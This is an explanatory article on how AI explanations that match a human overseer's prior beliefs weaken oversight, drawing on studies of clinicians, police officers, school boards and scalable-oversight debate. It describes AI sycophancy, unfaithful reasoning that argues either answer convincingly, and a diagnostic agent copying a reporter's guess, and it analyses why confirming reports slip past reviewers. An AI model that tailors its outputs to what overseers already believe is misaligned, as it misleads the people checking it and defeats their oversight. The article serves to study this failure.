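# When AI Explanations Confirm What Human Overseers Already Believe

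## What it means for an explanation to confirm an overseer's beliefs

In human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI), a person called the overseer, or reviewer, reads what a system has produced and then accepts, rejects or corrects it. Many systems give reasons for their answers, which ought to make the overseer's job easier, since a bad answer should come with a bad argument. But people more readily accept what fits with what they already think. If the AI's reasons match the overseer's expectations, the overseer may approve a wrong answer about as willingly as a right one. Psychologists, medical researchers and AI safety researchers have each studied parts of this problem, often under different names.

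Volvo Autonomous Solutions runs driverless haulage trucks at customer sites. When a truck stops unexpectedly, somebody files a ticket with the symptom, a rough time and sometimes a guess at the cause. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of language models that reads the ticket and the vehicle's recording and proposes causes. In early experiments, a single AI agent tended to adopt whatever cause the ticket suggested, and in a later test a single agent followed a misleading guess in one of 12 past incidents. Suppose the engineer who wrote that ticket also signs off the analysis. She wrongly suspected module A, and the report names module A and cites log entries that fit, so she approves it and the real fault stays in the truck. She believes a second investigator has independently reached her conclusion, but the report is repeating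 the guess from her ticket.

Her guess might also have been right. In another of the 12 incidents, only the AI analyst that had received the reporter's theory produced a fully correct hypothesis, so a rule of ignoring such theories could have meant missing it.

### Beliefs, explanations and biases

A confirming explanation is one whose stated reason for an AI output agrees with the overseer's prior belief about the question. The engineer, for example, believed that the fault was in module A before she saw any analysis. Overseers also hold prior beliefs about the system, such as "this model is usually right". Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, point out that even highly trained judges may assume that a model is very competent, since somebody is paying them to evaluate it. Either kind of belief can lead to approval, but only the belief about the question makes an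 explanation naming module A more welcome than one naming module B.

An AI can agree with a person's answer and still give reasons that the person rejects. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) studied this distinction in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*. For example, someone who puts family first might be offered a promotion. One AI advisor might recommend declining it because being present matters to the children, another because declining now leaves room for a bigger offer later. The 121 participants saw three advisors respond to eight such dilemmas. The advisor they most often wanted to consult (40% of selections) gave reasons based on their own leading value but a recommendation that went against it. These dilemmas have no correct answer, so the study could not test whether shared reasons make people miss errors. But the result suggests that agreement with a person's answer should be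 distinguished from agreement with their reasons.

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reports what actually produced the output. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that the explanations language models write for their own answers are highly plausible but questionably faithful, and that their plausibility can hide a lack of faithfulness. For *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X, and sometimes got a coherent argument for "yes" both times. A reader who already thinks X is bigger, and who sees only the argument for X, cannot tell that the model would have argued just as well for the reverse. Faithfulness does not guarantee correctness either, since an explanation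 can accurately report the bad reasoning behind a wrong answer.

Automation bias is relying on a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, or despite having such evidence. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, divide the resulting errors into omissions, where people overlook a problem that the machine failed to detect, and commissions, where they follow a wrong recommendation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* gives an example from the 2003 Iraq War. Operators of the US Army's Patriot missile system accepted its threat classifications even though they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. The system fired on a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew.

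Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, favour or remember information that supports what one already believes, whether or not a machine is involved. When an AI contradicts the overseer, automation bias predicts that the overseer will defer to it, while confirmation bias predicts that the overseer will keep their original view. When the AI agrees, both predict approval, so approval alone does not show which bias produced it. Researchers use the term selective adherence for following advice when it matches one's beliefs or stereotypes and disregarding it when it does not, whatever the cause.

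### Four cells

On a yes-or-no question, the overseer and the AI can each be right or wrong, which gives four possible cases. (With more than two possible answers, they can both be wrong and still disagree.) *Cognitive Challenges in Human-AI Collaboration* (Rosenbacke, 2025), a thesis on physicians who use AI advice, names three errors that can occur in these cases. In a true conflict error, the physician is wrong and overrides a correct AI. In a false conflict error, the physician is right but lets an incorrect AI change the diagnosis. In false confirmation, the physician is wrong and the AI supports that judgment by making the same mistake.

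*Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* (Wies, Hauser and Brinker, 2024) fills the table's cells with counts from a study of 109 clinicians. The clinicians judged whether skin lesions were melanomas or harmless moles, first alone and later with an AI that explained its answers. In the table, "accepted" means the clinician's final diagnosis matched the AI's.

| | AI is right | AI is wrong |
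|---|---|---|
| AI agrees with the overseer | Both are right, and the overseer should accept. Accepted: 795 of 853 (93%) | Both are wrong, and acceptance is false confirmation. Accepted: 131 of 150 (87%) |
| AI disagrees with the overseer | The overseer is wrong and should switch; refusing is a true conflict error. Accepted: 199 of 359 (55%) | The overseer is right and should hold firm; switching is a false conflict error. Accepted: 64 of 146 (44%) |

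The clinicians ended up with the AI's answer far more often when it matched their initial answer, whether or not it was correct. When both are wrong, the error is hard to notice in practice because nothing looks amiss. *AI and XAI Second Opinion* (Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues, 2024) discusses a proposal by Kempt and Nagel that physicians use AI for second opinions except when its conclusion diverges significantly from their own. Such a rule would let through every case in which the AI confirms a physician's wrong answer.

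### Acceptance and discrimination

The acceptance rate is the share of AI outputs that overseers end up agreeing with. Discrimination is the acceptance rate for right outputs minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones:

discrimination = P(accept | AI right) − P(accept | AI wrong)

An overseer who approves everything scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one who flips a coin also scores zero on average, which means their review adds nothing. This measure is close to the idea of appropriate reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental studies, treats reliance as appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference.

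The two numbers can move in opposite directions. In an invented case, an AI produces 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. An overseer first reviews the answers alone, then a similar batch with explanations tailored to what she expects.

| | Answers alone | With confirming explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs accepted | 60 of 80 (75%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 5 of 20 (25%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
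| Acceptance rate | 65% | 92% |
| Discrimination | 50 points | 15 points |
| Correct review decisions | 75 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

In the last row, her decisions are more accurate overall, but she now approves 16 wrong outputs, up from 5. Someone who approved all 100 without reading them would also have made 80 correct decisions. When an AI is usually right, simply agreeing with it produces fairly high accuracy, so an accuracy score alone won't show that an overseer has nearly stopped checking.

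The melanoma counts show a milder version of the same pattern. Before seeing any advice, the clinicians agreed with the AI's diagnosis in 70% of the cases where it was right and 51% of those where it was wrong, a discrimination of about 20 points. With the AI's explained advice, they agreed in 82% and 66%, a discrimination of 16 points. Overall acceptance rose from 67% to 79%, and correct diagnoses rose from 66% to 73%, still short of the 80% that the AI reached alone. The four-point drop in discrimination is small enough to be noise, but a gain in accuracy clearly need not come from better discrimination.

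### Agreement by coincidence

An overseer who never reads the AI's explanation will still "accept" every output that matches her own view. The clinicians and the AI gave the same diagnosis in 1,003 of 1,508 cases before the clinicians saw any of its output. A finding that people accept nearly all the advice that agrees with them is therefore almost true by definition, and it does not by itself show that the AI influenced anyone.

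The usual measures handle this badly. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) sets out two of them:

agreement fraction = decisions that match the system's ÷ all decisions

switch fraction = decisions switched to match the system's ÷ decisions with initial disagreement

The agreement fraction counts all coincidental agreement as reliance. The switch fraction leaves it out, but also discards the whole upper row of the four-cell table, including false confirmation. Raees and Papangelis describe stricter metrics, which track how often people take good advice against their own first answer and how often they resist bad advice. In their comparison, these metrics also have only "N/A" for every pattern that starts with agreement. An older convention counts people as over-relying on the AI if they were wrong, received the same wrong answer from it and stayed wrong, even though they may have ignored it. These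 measures therefore either exclude false confirmation or count it as the AI's influence without evidence.

Confidence is an obvious thing to measure because it can change even when the answer doesn't. Recchia and colleagues asked people for a probability before and after they consulted an AI, and compared the two as log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, a move from 90% to 99% (a change of 2.4) is much larger than a move from 50% to 60% (0.4). Some increase in confidence is reasonable, since agreement from an independent source is evidence, but it would be worrying if confidence rose just as much when the AI was wrong.

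Time spent checking is also a useful measure, provided that the experimenter compares the same cases with and without a fitting explanation, because people also get through easy cases quickly. Experimenters can also ask people directly to find mistakes. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 participants one AI argument about a moral scenario, often with a planted flaw. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then how far they agreed with the verdict and whether they would trust the system. Agreement and trust were strongly correlated (0.82), and participants who agreed more flagged fewer errors (−0.29). The order of the questions may explain part of the second correlation, since people who have just reported an error will naturally agree less. Question order is a less likely explanation for the effect of tone. Confident wording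 reduced the share of people who reported an error but left agreement and trust roughly unchanged, so an experimenter who recorded only agreement would have missed the effect.

A control group that answers twice without any advice shows how often people change their minds anyway. This matters for the melanoma counts, which include 58 cases where a clinician abandoned a correct diagnosis that the AI shared. Wies and colleagues suggest that unrealistic explanations might be the cause. But the readings were at least two weeks apart, and people sometimes judge the same picture differently the second time. We cannot tell from the counts alone whether the explanations or this ordinary variation caused the changes.

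Most of these comparisons need a record of what the person thought beforehand. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) includes this prior judgment in its definition of reliance, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed collected one. However, Rosenbacke observed physicians clinging to an incorrect first diagnosis, which he calls commitment bias, so asking people to state their belief first may also make them less willing to change it.

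### When the overseer cannot check the answer

The engineer with the truck could in principle settle her question by repairing module A and seeing whether the truck stops again. Overseers often lack such a test in scalable oversight, a set of methods meant to let them supervise AI systems more capable than they are.

In debate, a method Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge decides between them. The method depends on true arguments being systematically more persuasive to the judge. Recchia and colleagues write that the judge would ideally have no prior leaning and not know which answer the model itself favours, but they doubt that real conditions will always meet this ideal. Experiments would have to test how well debate works when the judge already leans toward one answer.

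Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which one AI argues for an assigned answer. That answer is usually correct half the time, so a judge who believes every consultant scores 50%. In open consultancy, the AI argues for the answer it prefers, so the same judge scores whatever the AI scores, say 75%. Open consultancy is closer to how people ordinarily use AI, but a judge can again have respectable accuracy with very little discrimination, as in the invented example.

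An overseer who can't check an answer directly has to judge it by the argument given for it, and much of what she can compare that argument with is what she already believes. The problem is worse for questions that no human expert can answer, because nobody has the correct answer to compare with afterwards. Even knowing the correct answer may not be enough to judge an explanation. In the truck study, two experts who knew the actual fix for each of the 12 incidents rated the causes that the full system had ranked highest. One expert found an acceptable explanation among the top three in nine incidents, and the other did in four.

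## Why a fitting explanation is believed

Trusting a source more when it agrees with you is partly reasonable. Suppose an engineer is 80% sure that a fault lies in module A, and module B is the only other possibility. She is about to consult an AI she has never used, which she thinks is equally likely to be a good system that names the right module 90% of the time or a poor one that does so 50% of the time.

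A good system would name A in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of such cases, and a poor one in 50%. If the AI does name A, Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(good | says A) = (0.5 × 0.74) / (0.5 × 0.74 + 0.5 × 0.50) ≈ 0.60

If it names B, the same formula gives (0.5 × 0.26) / (0.5 × 0.26 + 0.5 × 0.50) ≈ 0.34. Her opinion of the AI therefore rises or falls before anyone has opened up the truck. Her belief about the fault changes too. As far as she knows, the AI is right 70% of the time on average, so

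P(fault in A | says A) = (0.8 × 0.7) / (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3) ≈ 0.90

If the AI names B, she still leans towards A, at 0.63, and thinks less of the AI.

*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) builds an economic model of news on this kind of inference. In its example, a newspaper reports that scientists have achieved cold fusion, and a reader who thinks this very unlikely can sensibly conclude that the newspaper has poor information or poor judgment.

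If the engineer is wrong and the fault is in B, a good system will usually identify B, which lowers her credence that the system is good. On average, that credence falls from 0.50 to 0.37 for a good system but only to 0.47 for a poor one. She has made no mistake in reasoning, but her one false belief has led her to mark down the better system more.

The AI in this example gives only an answer. An explanation gives the engineer more statements to compare with what she knows, and by the same logic each match can raise her opinion of the source. If the report correctly mentions a voltage drop that she saw herself, that is evidence of some competence, but it doesn't show that the drop caused the truck to stop.

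### When the source repeats her view

These calculations assume that the AI reaches its answer independently. Now suppose it reads her ticket and names whichever module she named. It would say A whether the fault was in A or in B, so its answer carries no information:

P(fault in A | says A) = (0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.80

| | Credence that the AI is good | Belief that the fault is in A |
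|---|---|---|
| Before consulting the AI | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| An independent AI names A | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| An independent AI names B | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| An AI that always repeats her view names A | 0.50 | 0.80 |

An engineer who doesn't know about the copying will still raise her confidence to 90%. If she runs the analysis three times and treats each run as new evidence, she ends up 96% sure of module A and 82% sure that the system is a good one. She is mistakenly treating a source that depends on her as independent.

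If she only suspects that the AI copied her, and puts the chance at 50%, hearing A should raise her confidence in A from 0.80 to 0.84. Hearing B should still lower it to 0.63, because an AI that copied her would never have said B. Disagreement from a source that may be telling her what she wants to hear should therefore change her confidence more than agreement does.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives a more general version of the argument. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what its user believes. In the analysis, a person sees some initial data, adopts a hypothesis h\*, and tells an AI about it. The AI replies with examples drawn from p(d | h\*), the data one would expect if h\* were true, rather than from the true process that generates the data. Averaged over many such people, the probability of each hypothesis stays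 where the initial data left it, so the group learns nothing. Yet each person who takes the examples as independent evidence grows more confident in the hypothesis they started with, even without any confirmation bias.

Their experiment used a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. The 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and tried to work out the rule behind them, which was simply that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds they stated a guess and their confidence in it, and between rounds an AI agent showed them another sequence. When the sequences came from a list that ignored their guesses, 29.5% found the rule. When the AI picked sequences to fit their guesses, 8.4% did, and with an ordinary chatbot that had no instructions about choosing sequences, 5.9% did. The ordinary chatbot also raised confidence about as much as a deliberately sycophantic one. (The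 confidence results are less secure, since 16% of the people who saw random sequences never gave a final rating, against 2% of those who saw confirming ones.)

Sequences chosen to contradict the participant's guess helped surprisingly little. Only 14.1% of the people who saw them found the rule, and the difference between this and the 8.4% could be due to chance. The experiment shows that people learn poorly from examples chosen to fit their hypothesis. It can't show that participants were reasoning like Bayesians with a false assumption, because people who enjoy being right would also have done badly.

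### Why a source would conform

A source that depends on its reputation has reason to take advantage of all this. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, a few newspapers always know the truth, and the rest receive a signal that is correct with probability π. Readers want only the truth. They believe A with probability θ, which is at least one half but less than π. If they never find out what really happened, an ordinary newspaper protects its reputation by reporting A exactly as often as a perfect newspaper would. To do so, it has to misreport some of the evidence it receives for B:

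share of B signals reported as A = (2θ − 1)(1 − π) / (θ(1 − π) + (1 − θ)π)

If readers are 80% sure of A and the newspaper's signal is 90% accurate, the newspaper suppresses 23% of its evidence against A. Readers in this model understand what the newspaper is doing. They no longer think better of it for agreeing with them, since a perfect newspaper would agree just as often, but they still don't see the suppressed evidence.

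The slant shrinks as readers become more likely to learn the truth later, and it disappears once that likelihood is high enough. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore expect little slant in weather forecasts and more in coverage of a foreign war. A diagnosis that a mechanic will test tomorrow is like a weather forecast. Scalable oversight is meant for questions that are more like coverage of the war, because the overseer may never learn the right answer.

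Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, found a similar incentive inside firms. The Overcoming Bias post *Why Yes Men* sets out the basic model. A boss wants to estimate a number X. An employee can get a noisy signal of X, which is more accurate the harder he works. The boss has only a rougher estimate of her own, and nobody will ever know more about X than these two. She wants to pay for effort but can judge his report only against her own estimate, so she pays him according to how close he comes to it.

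Suppose the number is the right torque for a bolt. The boss thinks it is 40 newton-metres, and the employee's tests point to 50. If he has no idea what she thinks, his best forecast of her figure is his own best estimate of the truth, so he reports 50 and has reason to test carefully. Once he learns that she thinks 40, he does best to report 40. He is also better off finding out her opinion than testing bolts, although she gains nothing from hearing it repeated.

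The boss in this model should hide her estimate until the employee has reported. Overcoming Bias points out that real bosses with yes-men usually reveal theirs first, and suggests that they may want to show dominance or impress their own superiors with how well the team agrees. An engineer who writes her suspicion on a ticket also reveals her estimate first, though usually just to be helpful.

Other economists have disputed how widely the incentive applies. Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to give up incentive pay so that its workers stay honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, describe the opposite temptation, to defy an instruction in order to seem able. Conformity therefore depends on what the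 superior rewards. Training that rewards a language model for human approval may create a similar incentive, and Batista and Griffiths attribute chatbots' agreeableness partly to such training.

### Arguments with believable conclusions

In the models above, a source misleads people who reason well. Psychologists have found that people also read an argument less critically when they like its conclusion.

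In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) gave students short passages containing two premises and asked whether a conclusion followed. In one problem, the premises were that nothing addictive is cheap and that some cigarettes are cheap, and the conclusion was that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, because the premises could hold even if every addictive thing were a cigarette. Other problems had valid arguments, unbelievable conclusions or both. The instructions were to assume that everything in the passage was true and to say "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed.

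The table gives the share of students who accepted each kind of argument. Discrimination here is the acceptance rate for valid arguments minus the rate for invalid ones.

| | Believable, valid | Believable, invalid | Discrimination | Unbelievable, valid | Unbelievable, invalid | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 (24 students) | 92% | 92% | 0 points | 46% | 8% | 38 points |
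| Experiment 2 (64 students) | 86% | 66% | 20 points | 62% | 13% | 49 points |
| Experiment 3 (32 students) | 91% | 67% | 24 points | 53% | 6% | 47 points |

In the first experiment, students accepted bad arguments for believable conclusions exactly as often as good ones. They did better in the later experiments, but in all three they were much better at telling good arguments from bad when they disbelieved the conclusion. Some of the difference may come from a greater readiness to say "yes" to anything believable rather than from less attention to logic, but an overseer with either habit would approve the same bad arguments.

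Evans and colleagues also recorded how the students explained their answers. In the first experiment, 22 students accepted the invalid argument with the believable conclusion, and only six mentioned both premises when they explained why. This suggests that many never checked the argument, although people don't always report their own reasoning accurately.

Newstead, Pollard and colleagues describe two main explanations of belief bias in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. On the selective scrutiny account, people look at the conclusion first and work through the logic only if they find it unbelievable. On the misinterpreted necessity account, people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, and may accept a conclusion that the premises merely allow. When Evans and colleagues stressed necessity more heavily in their third experiment, students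 still accepted 67% of the invalid but believable conclusions, so any misunderstanding was hard to remove.

A later study casts doubt on the simplest form of selective scrutiny. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* argues, from how long people inspect a problem, that they process belief and logic in parallel and need extra time when the two conflict. If so, someone reading a bad argument for a welcome conclusion may partly sense that the argument is flawed but accept it anyway. A reviewer's hesitation might therefore be informative even when her final decision is not.

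### Evidence on disputed questions

Syllogisms have correct answers, but most explanations that overseers read offer evidence of uncertain strength. In the best-known experiment on such evidence, *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and chose 48 with firm views on capital punishment, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't, along with criticisms of each. The experimenters varied which research method went with which result, so that a preference for one method couldn't explain which study the students favoured.

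On a convincingness scale from −8 to 8, supporters gave the study that found deterrence a 1.4 and the other study a −1.8. Opponents gave them −2.1 and 0.1. Each group also thought the study that supported its view was better conducted. Lord and colleagues call this biased assimilation, in which people take agreeable evidence at face value and examine disagreeable evidence critically.

They also reported that the students ended up further apart, but this finding has held up less well. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people and found similar ratings and similar self-reported polarization. But the original study had no control group, and it asked people how much their views had changed instead of measuring those views before and after. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people different amounts of evidence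 for and against deterrence, supporters and opponents both moved in the direction of the evidence they received. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that mixed evidence only occasionally makes moderate people more extreme. So an overseer may call an unwelcome explanation weak and still give it some weight.

Experts judge evidence in a similar way. In a study published in 1993, Jonathan Koehler sent scientists an account of a hypothetical experiment on extrasensory perception (ESP) and asked them to rate its quality. The details here come from *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), a blog post about the study. Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists and 131 sceptics, of whom 38% and 30% replied. The methods were good in some versions of the account and bad in others, for example in how the experimenters randomised the trials. The versions also differed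 in whether the result favoured ESP. Both groups gave higher ratings when the result matched their beliefs. The tendency looked somewhat stronger among the sceptics, but the difference was only marginally significant. In their written comments, the scientists were no less negative about the good methods than about the bad ones.

A sceptic could defend this. If ESP doesn't exist, an experiment that finds it has probably gone wrong somewhere, even if the write-up looks clean. Gentzkow and Shapiro likewise consider the capital punishment ratings consistent with Bayesian reasoning. Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that two groups can even grow further apart while evaluating the evidence without bias.

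That defence works less well for the arguments in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* (Edwards and Smith, 1996), because they had no hidden method that might have gone wrong. The study's 54 participants rated 14 arguments, each with one premise and one conclusion, on seven issues. One argument was that the death penalty should be abolished because it risks killing innocent people. The instructions asked participants to rate how far the conclusion followed from the premise, not whether the conclusion was true. On five of the seven issues, participants still rated arguments against their own position about half as strong as arguments for it.

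They also spent longer reading the unwelcome arguments on those five issues. When Edwards and Smith later gave them three minutes to write down their thoughts about a conclusion, those who disagreed with it wrote more objections. Edwards and Smith propose that every argument automatically brings some beliefs to mind, and that people deliberately search for counterarguments only when the argument clashes with those beliefs. Taber and Lodge, in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found the same uneven treatment of arguments about gun control and affirmative action. Their participants also sought out arguments from their own side when they were free to choose.

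### Telling the two accounts apart

Extra reading time doesn't show which account is right, since a Bayesian with limited time might also look harder at anything surprising. A better test would be to tell the engineer that the AI always repeats her view. If she trusted it only because she took its agreement as independent evidence, her belief in module A should go back to 0.80. If instead she doesn't examine arguments she likes, the warning might not make her read the log entries more carefully.

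The warning would have to be definite, because some remaining trust after a vague one is not proof of bias. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who reasons perfectly and knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic. Knowing this makes the user less likely to spiral into a false belief but doesn't remove the risk. In the engineer's case, a rise from 0.80 to 0.84 was still reasonable with a 50% chance of copying.

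The accounts also differ about what happens when the AI next diagnoses a fault on which the engineer has no opinion. The Bayesian engineer has learned something about how reliable the AI is in general, so she should give its new diagnosis a 74% chance of being right if it agreed with her last time and 64% if it disagreed. Uneven scrutiny gives no reason for this difference, because she has no belief for the new explanation to fit.

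None of the experiments in this section included such a warning or tested for a carry-over. The experiments by Evans and colleagues and by Edwards and Smith come closest to separating the two accounts, because their instructions made the quality of the source irrelevant and belief still swayed people's judgments. Inference about the source can't easily explain those results, unless participants ignored the instructions and judged whether the conclusions were true. The capital punishment and ESP ratings fit either account, and both processes could well occur in the same person.

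The two problems call for different remedies. Keeping the engineer's guess from the AI would make its agreement count as evidence again, but would also deprive the AI of a clue that is sometimes right. It would not stop her from reading a welcome explanation too generously. That would require changing how she reads, for example by having her consider the opposite conclusion.

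## Experiments on advice that agrees with officials, police and teachers

Police officers, civil servants and teachers increasingly use AI systems that recommend what to do, often on matters where they already have a view. Automation bias would lead them to accept even recommendations that conflict with that view, while selective adherence would lead them to disregard those recommendations. Most experiments on this question outside medicine varied the advice but not the reasons given for it, so they are better evidence about advice that matches people's views than about explanations that do.

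### Police officers and escape routes

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *‘Just like I thought’*, asked 124 Dutch police officers to imagine helping to close off the area around a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. A mock AI system, based on one the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of two places to go, chosen at random, with or without a one-sentence reason. The researchers had interviewed other officers to learn which place most would favour. Cash-machine robbers, for example, usually escape by motorway, so the spot that fitted professional judgment was the one near the motorway entrance rather than the one on another road. The officers completed 294 scenarios in total and rated their trust in the recommendations from 1 to 7.

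| Average trust | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation fits professional judgment | 5.26 | 5.25 |
| Recommendation does not fit | 4.73 | 4.98 |

Officers trusted the fitting recommendations more, by 0.38 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62), or about a third of a standard deviation. Some of this difference may reflect who was in each group, because among officers who saw no explanation, those with fitting advice reported more trust in technology generally. Among officers who saw an explanation, the groups were well matched on general trust in technology, and the difference in trust in the recommendations was smaller, at 0.27 points.

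Explanations had no significant effect on trust. If confirming explanations were especially persuasive, they should have raised trust most for recommendations that fit officers' expectations, but trust visibly rose only for those that didn't. This is weak evidence because the study had so few officers. The data are compatible with explanations adding up to 0.37 points more trust to fitting advice than to other advice, or up to 0.89 points less. The explanations were also thin, since an officer who already expects robbers to use the motorway learns little from reading that they often do. Some explanations in other experiments have changed what people accept.

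Selten and colleagues conclude that police officers follow advice that confirms what they already thought. They infer this from the findings that officers trusted such advice more and were more likely to follow advice they trusted more. They don't report how often officers followed advice that matched their judgment compared with advice that didn't. Their regression implies that the difference in trust alone would raise the rate at which officers follow advice only from about 57% to 59%. The real difference could be larger, since agreement might affect officers' choices without affecting their trust.

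Even a large gap could be coincidence, since some officers would have headed for the motorway anyway. A fifth group chose without any recommendation and would have shown how common this was, but the researchers left it out of the analysis because it wasn't relevant to their registered hypotheses. The trust ratings are less open to this problem because officers had to judge the recommendation itself.

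The officers probably didn't ignore the AI altogether. The regression also implies that they chose the recommended place about 58% of the time. If they had always chosen the place that fitted professional judgment, they would have matched the AI in only 132 of the 294 scenarios, or 45%.

### Answering before the advice arrives

Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, accounted for coincidental agreement by having people answer every question twice, before and after advice. They recruited more than 1,100 online workers, 436 of them for the main analysis. Each person judged 32 items of one kind, such as which city a photograph showed or whether an online comment was sarcastic, by moving a slider between "definitely" one answer and "definitely" the other. The researchers gave the same advice whether they labeled it as coming from an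 AI or from people, and told everyone it was 80% accurate.

When the advice agreed with someone's first answer, the odds that they would noticeably move the slider were about a fifth of the odds when it disagreed. Agreement was also associated with greater certainty in the original answer. This second result is partly built into the measure, which counts movement towards the original answer as positive, so anyone who gives the advice some weight will tend to score higher after agreement than after disagreement.

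Unbiased people could produce both results. As in the engineer's case, disagreement from an independent source should change a fairly sure person's confidence more than agreement does, and people who start near the end of the slider have little room to become surer. The questions had correct answers, but the published regressions don't separate cases where the person and the advice were both wrong from cases where both were right, so they can't show whether confidence rose just as much when both were wrong. A smaller experiment, in which 37 dermatologists decided whether to biopsy skin lesions, found the same pattern and doesn't answer that question either.

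Participants' beliefs about the source of the advice also affected how often they changed their answers. On three of the four tasks, they did so more often for the AI than for other people. On sarcasm, the only task where they expected people to do better than the AI, they changed their answers less often for the AI (34%) than for people (40%).

### Dutch school boards

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested automation bias and selective adherence in the same setting. Participants played members of a Dutch school board, a role open to ordinary citizens, and had to choose which of three new teachers to let go. Each teacher had a short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted future performance. Some participants read that an algorithm had produced the scores and others that consultants had, with 95% accuracy in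 both cases. The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to decide which to believe. The table gives the share who let the lowest-scoring teacher go.

| | Algorithm's score | Consultants' score |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (605 citizens) | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Study 2 (904 citizens) | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Study 3 (1,345 civil servants) | 4.8% | 8.6% |

The differences in the first two studies are small enough to be chance. In the third, civil servants were significantly less willing to follow the algorithm than the human expert. Coincidental agreement can't explain these comparisons, because people who would have dismissed that teacher anyway should be equally common in both columns. The studies are therefore good evidence that participants didn't favour the algorithm over human experts. They are weaker evidence about habitual deference, because participants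 made a single decision with contrary evidence in front of them. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc point out that automation bias in aviation and medicine developed among people who routinely used reliable machines.

To test selective adherence, the researchers gave the lowest-scoring teacher either a typical Dutch surname or the Moroccan surname El Amrani. They expected participants to follow the score more often when it matched a negative stereotype. They analysed only the responses of participants of Dutch descent.

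| Share who followed the low score | Moroccan-Dutch teacher | Dutch teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, all (792 people) | 12.3% | 8.6% | +3.7 points |
| Study 2, algorithm | 11.6% | 10.6% | +1.0 |
| Study 2, consultants | 12.9% | 6.2% | +6.7 |
| Study 3, all (1,203 people) | 5.0% | 8.3% | −3.3 |
| Study 3, algorithm | 2.7% | 5.9% | −3.2 |
| Study 3, consultants | 7.1% | 10.7% | −3.6 |

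The overall difference in study 2 amounts to about 14 people. It is significant on the one-sided test the researchers had planned (p = 0.04) but not on a two-sided one (p = 0.08). Nearly all of it comes from the people who saw the consultants' score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc note that the gap between the two sources could be due to chance, and conclude that selective adherence applies to both. But the algorithm results alone provide almost no evidence for it, because a one-point difference in groups of this size is compatible with a true difference of anywhere from about −5 to +7 points.

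Agreement by coincidence is a problem for this result because nobody made the decision without a score. A participant who would have dismissed El Amrani regardless still counts as having followed the advice, so Study 2 may have measured plain discrimination. Kentucky court records that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc cite have a similar weakness. Judges there were more likely to override low risk scores for black defendants than similar scores for white defendants, but they might have treated the defendants differently without any scores. Experiments by Green and Chen, which they also cite, are stronger because some participants judged defendants without an algorithm. Lay participants followed the algorithm more closely when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

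### The childcare benefits scandal

The civil servants in study 3 were less likely to follow a low score against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher, the reverse of what selective adherence predicts. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc attribute this to a scandal that broke as they were preparing the survey. The Dutch tax authority had used a learning algorithm, with nationality among its criteria, to select childcare benefit claims for staff to check. Officials wrongly accused many families of fraud, often those of Moroccan, Turkish or Dutch Antillean origin, and some had to repay tens of thousands of euros. The country's data protection authority ruled that both the algorithm's selection and the officials' own investigations were discriminatory. The government resigned in mid-January 2021, and the survey ran from 2 to 22 February.

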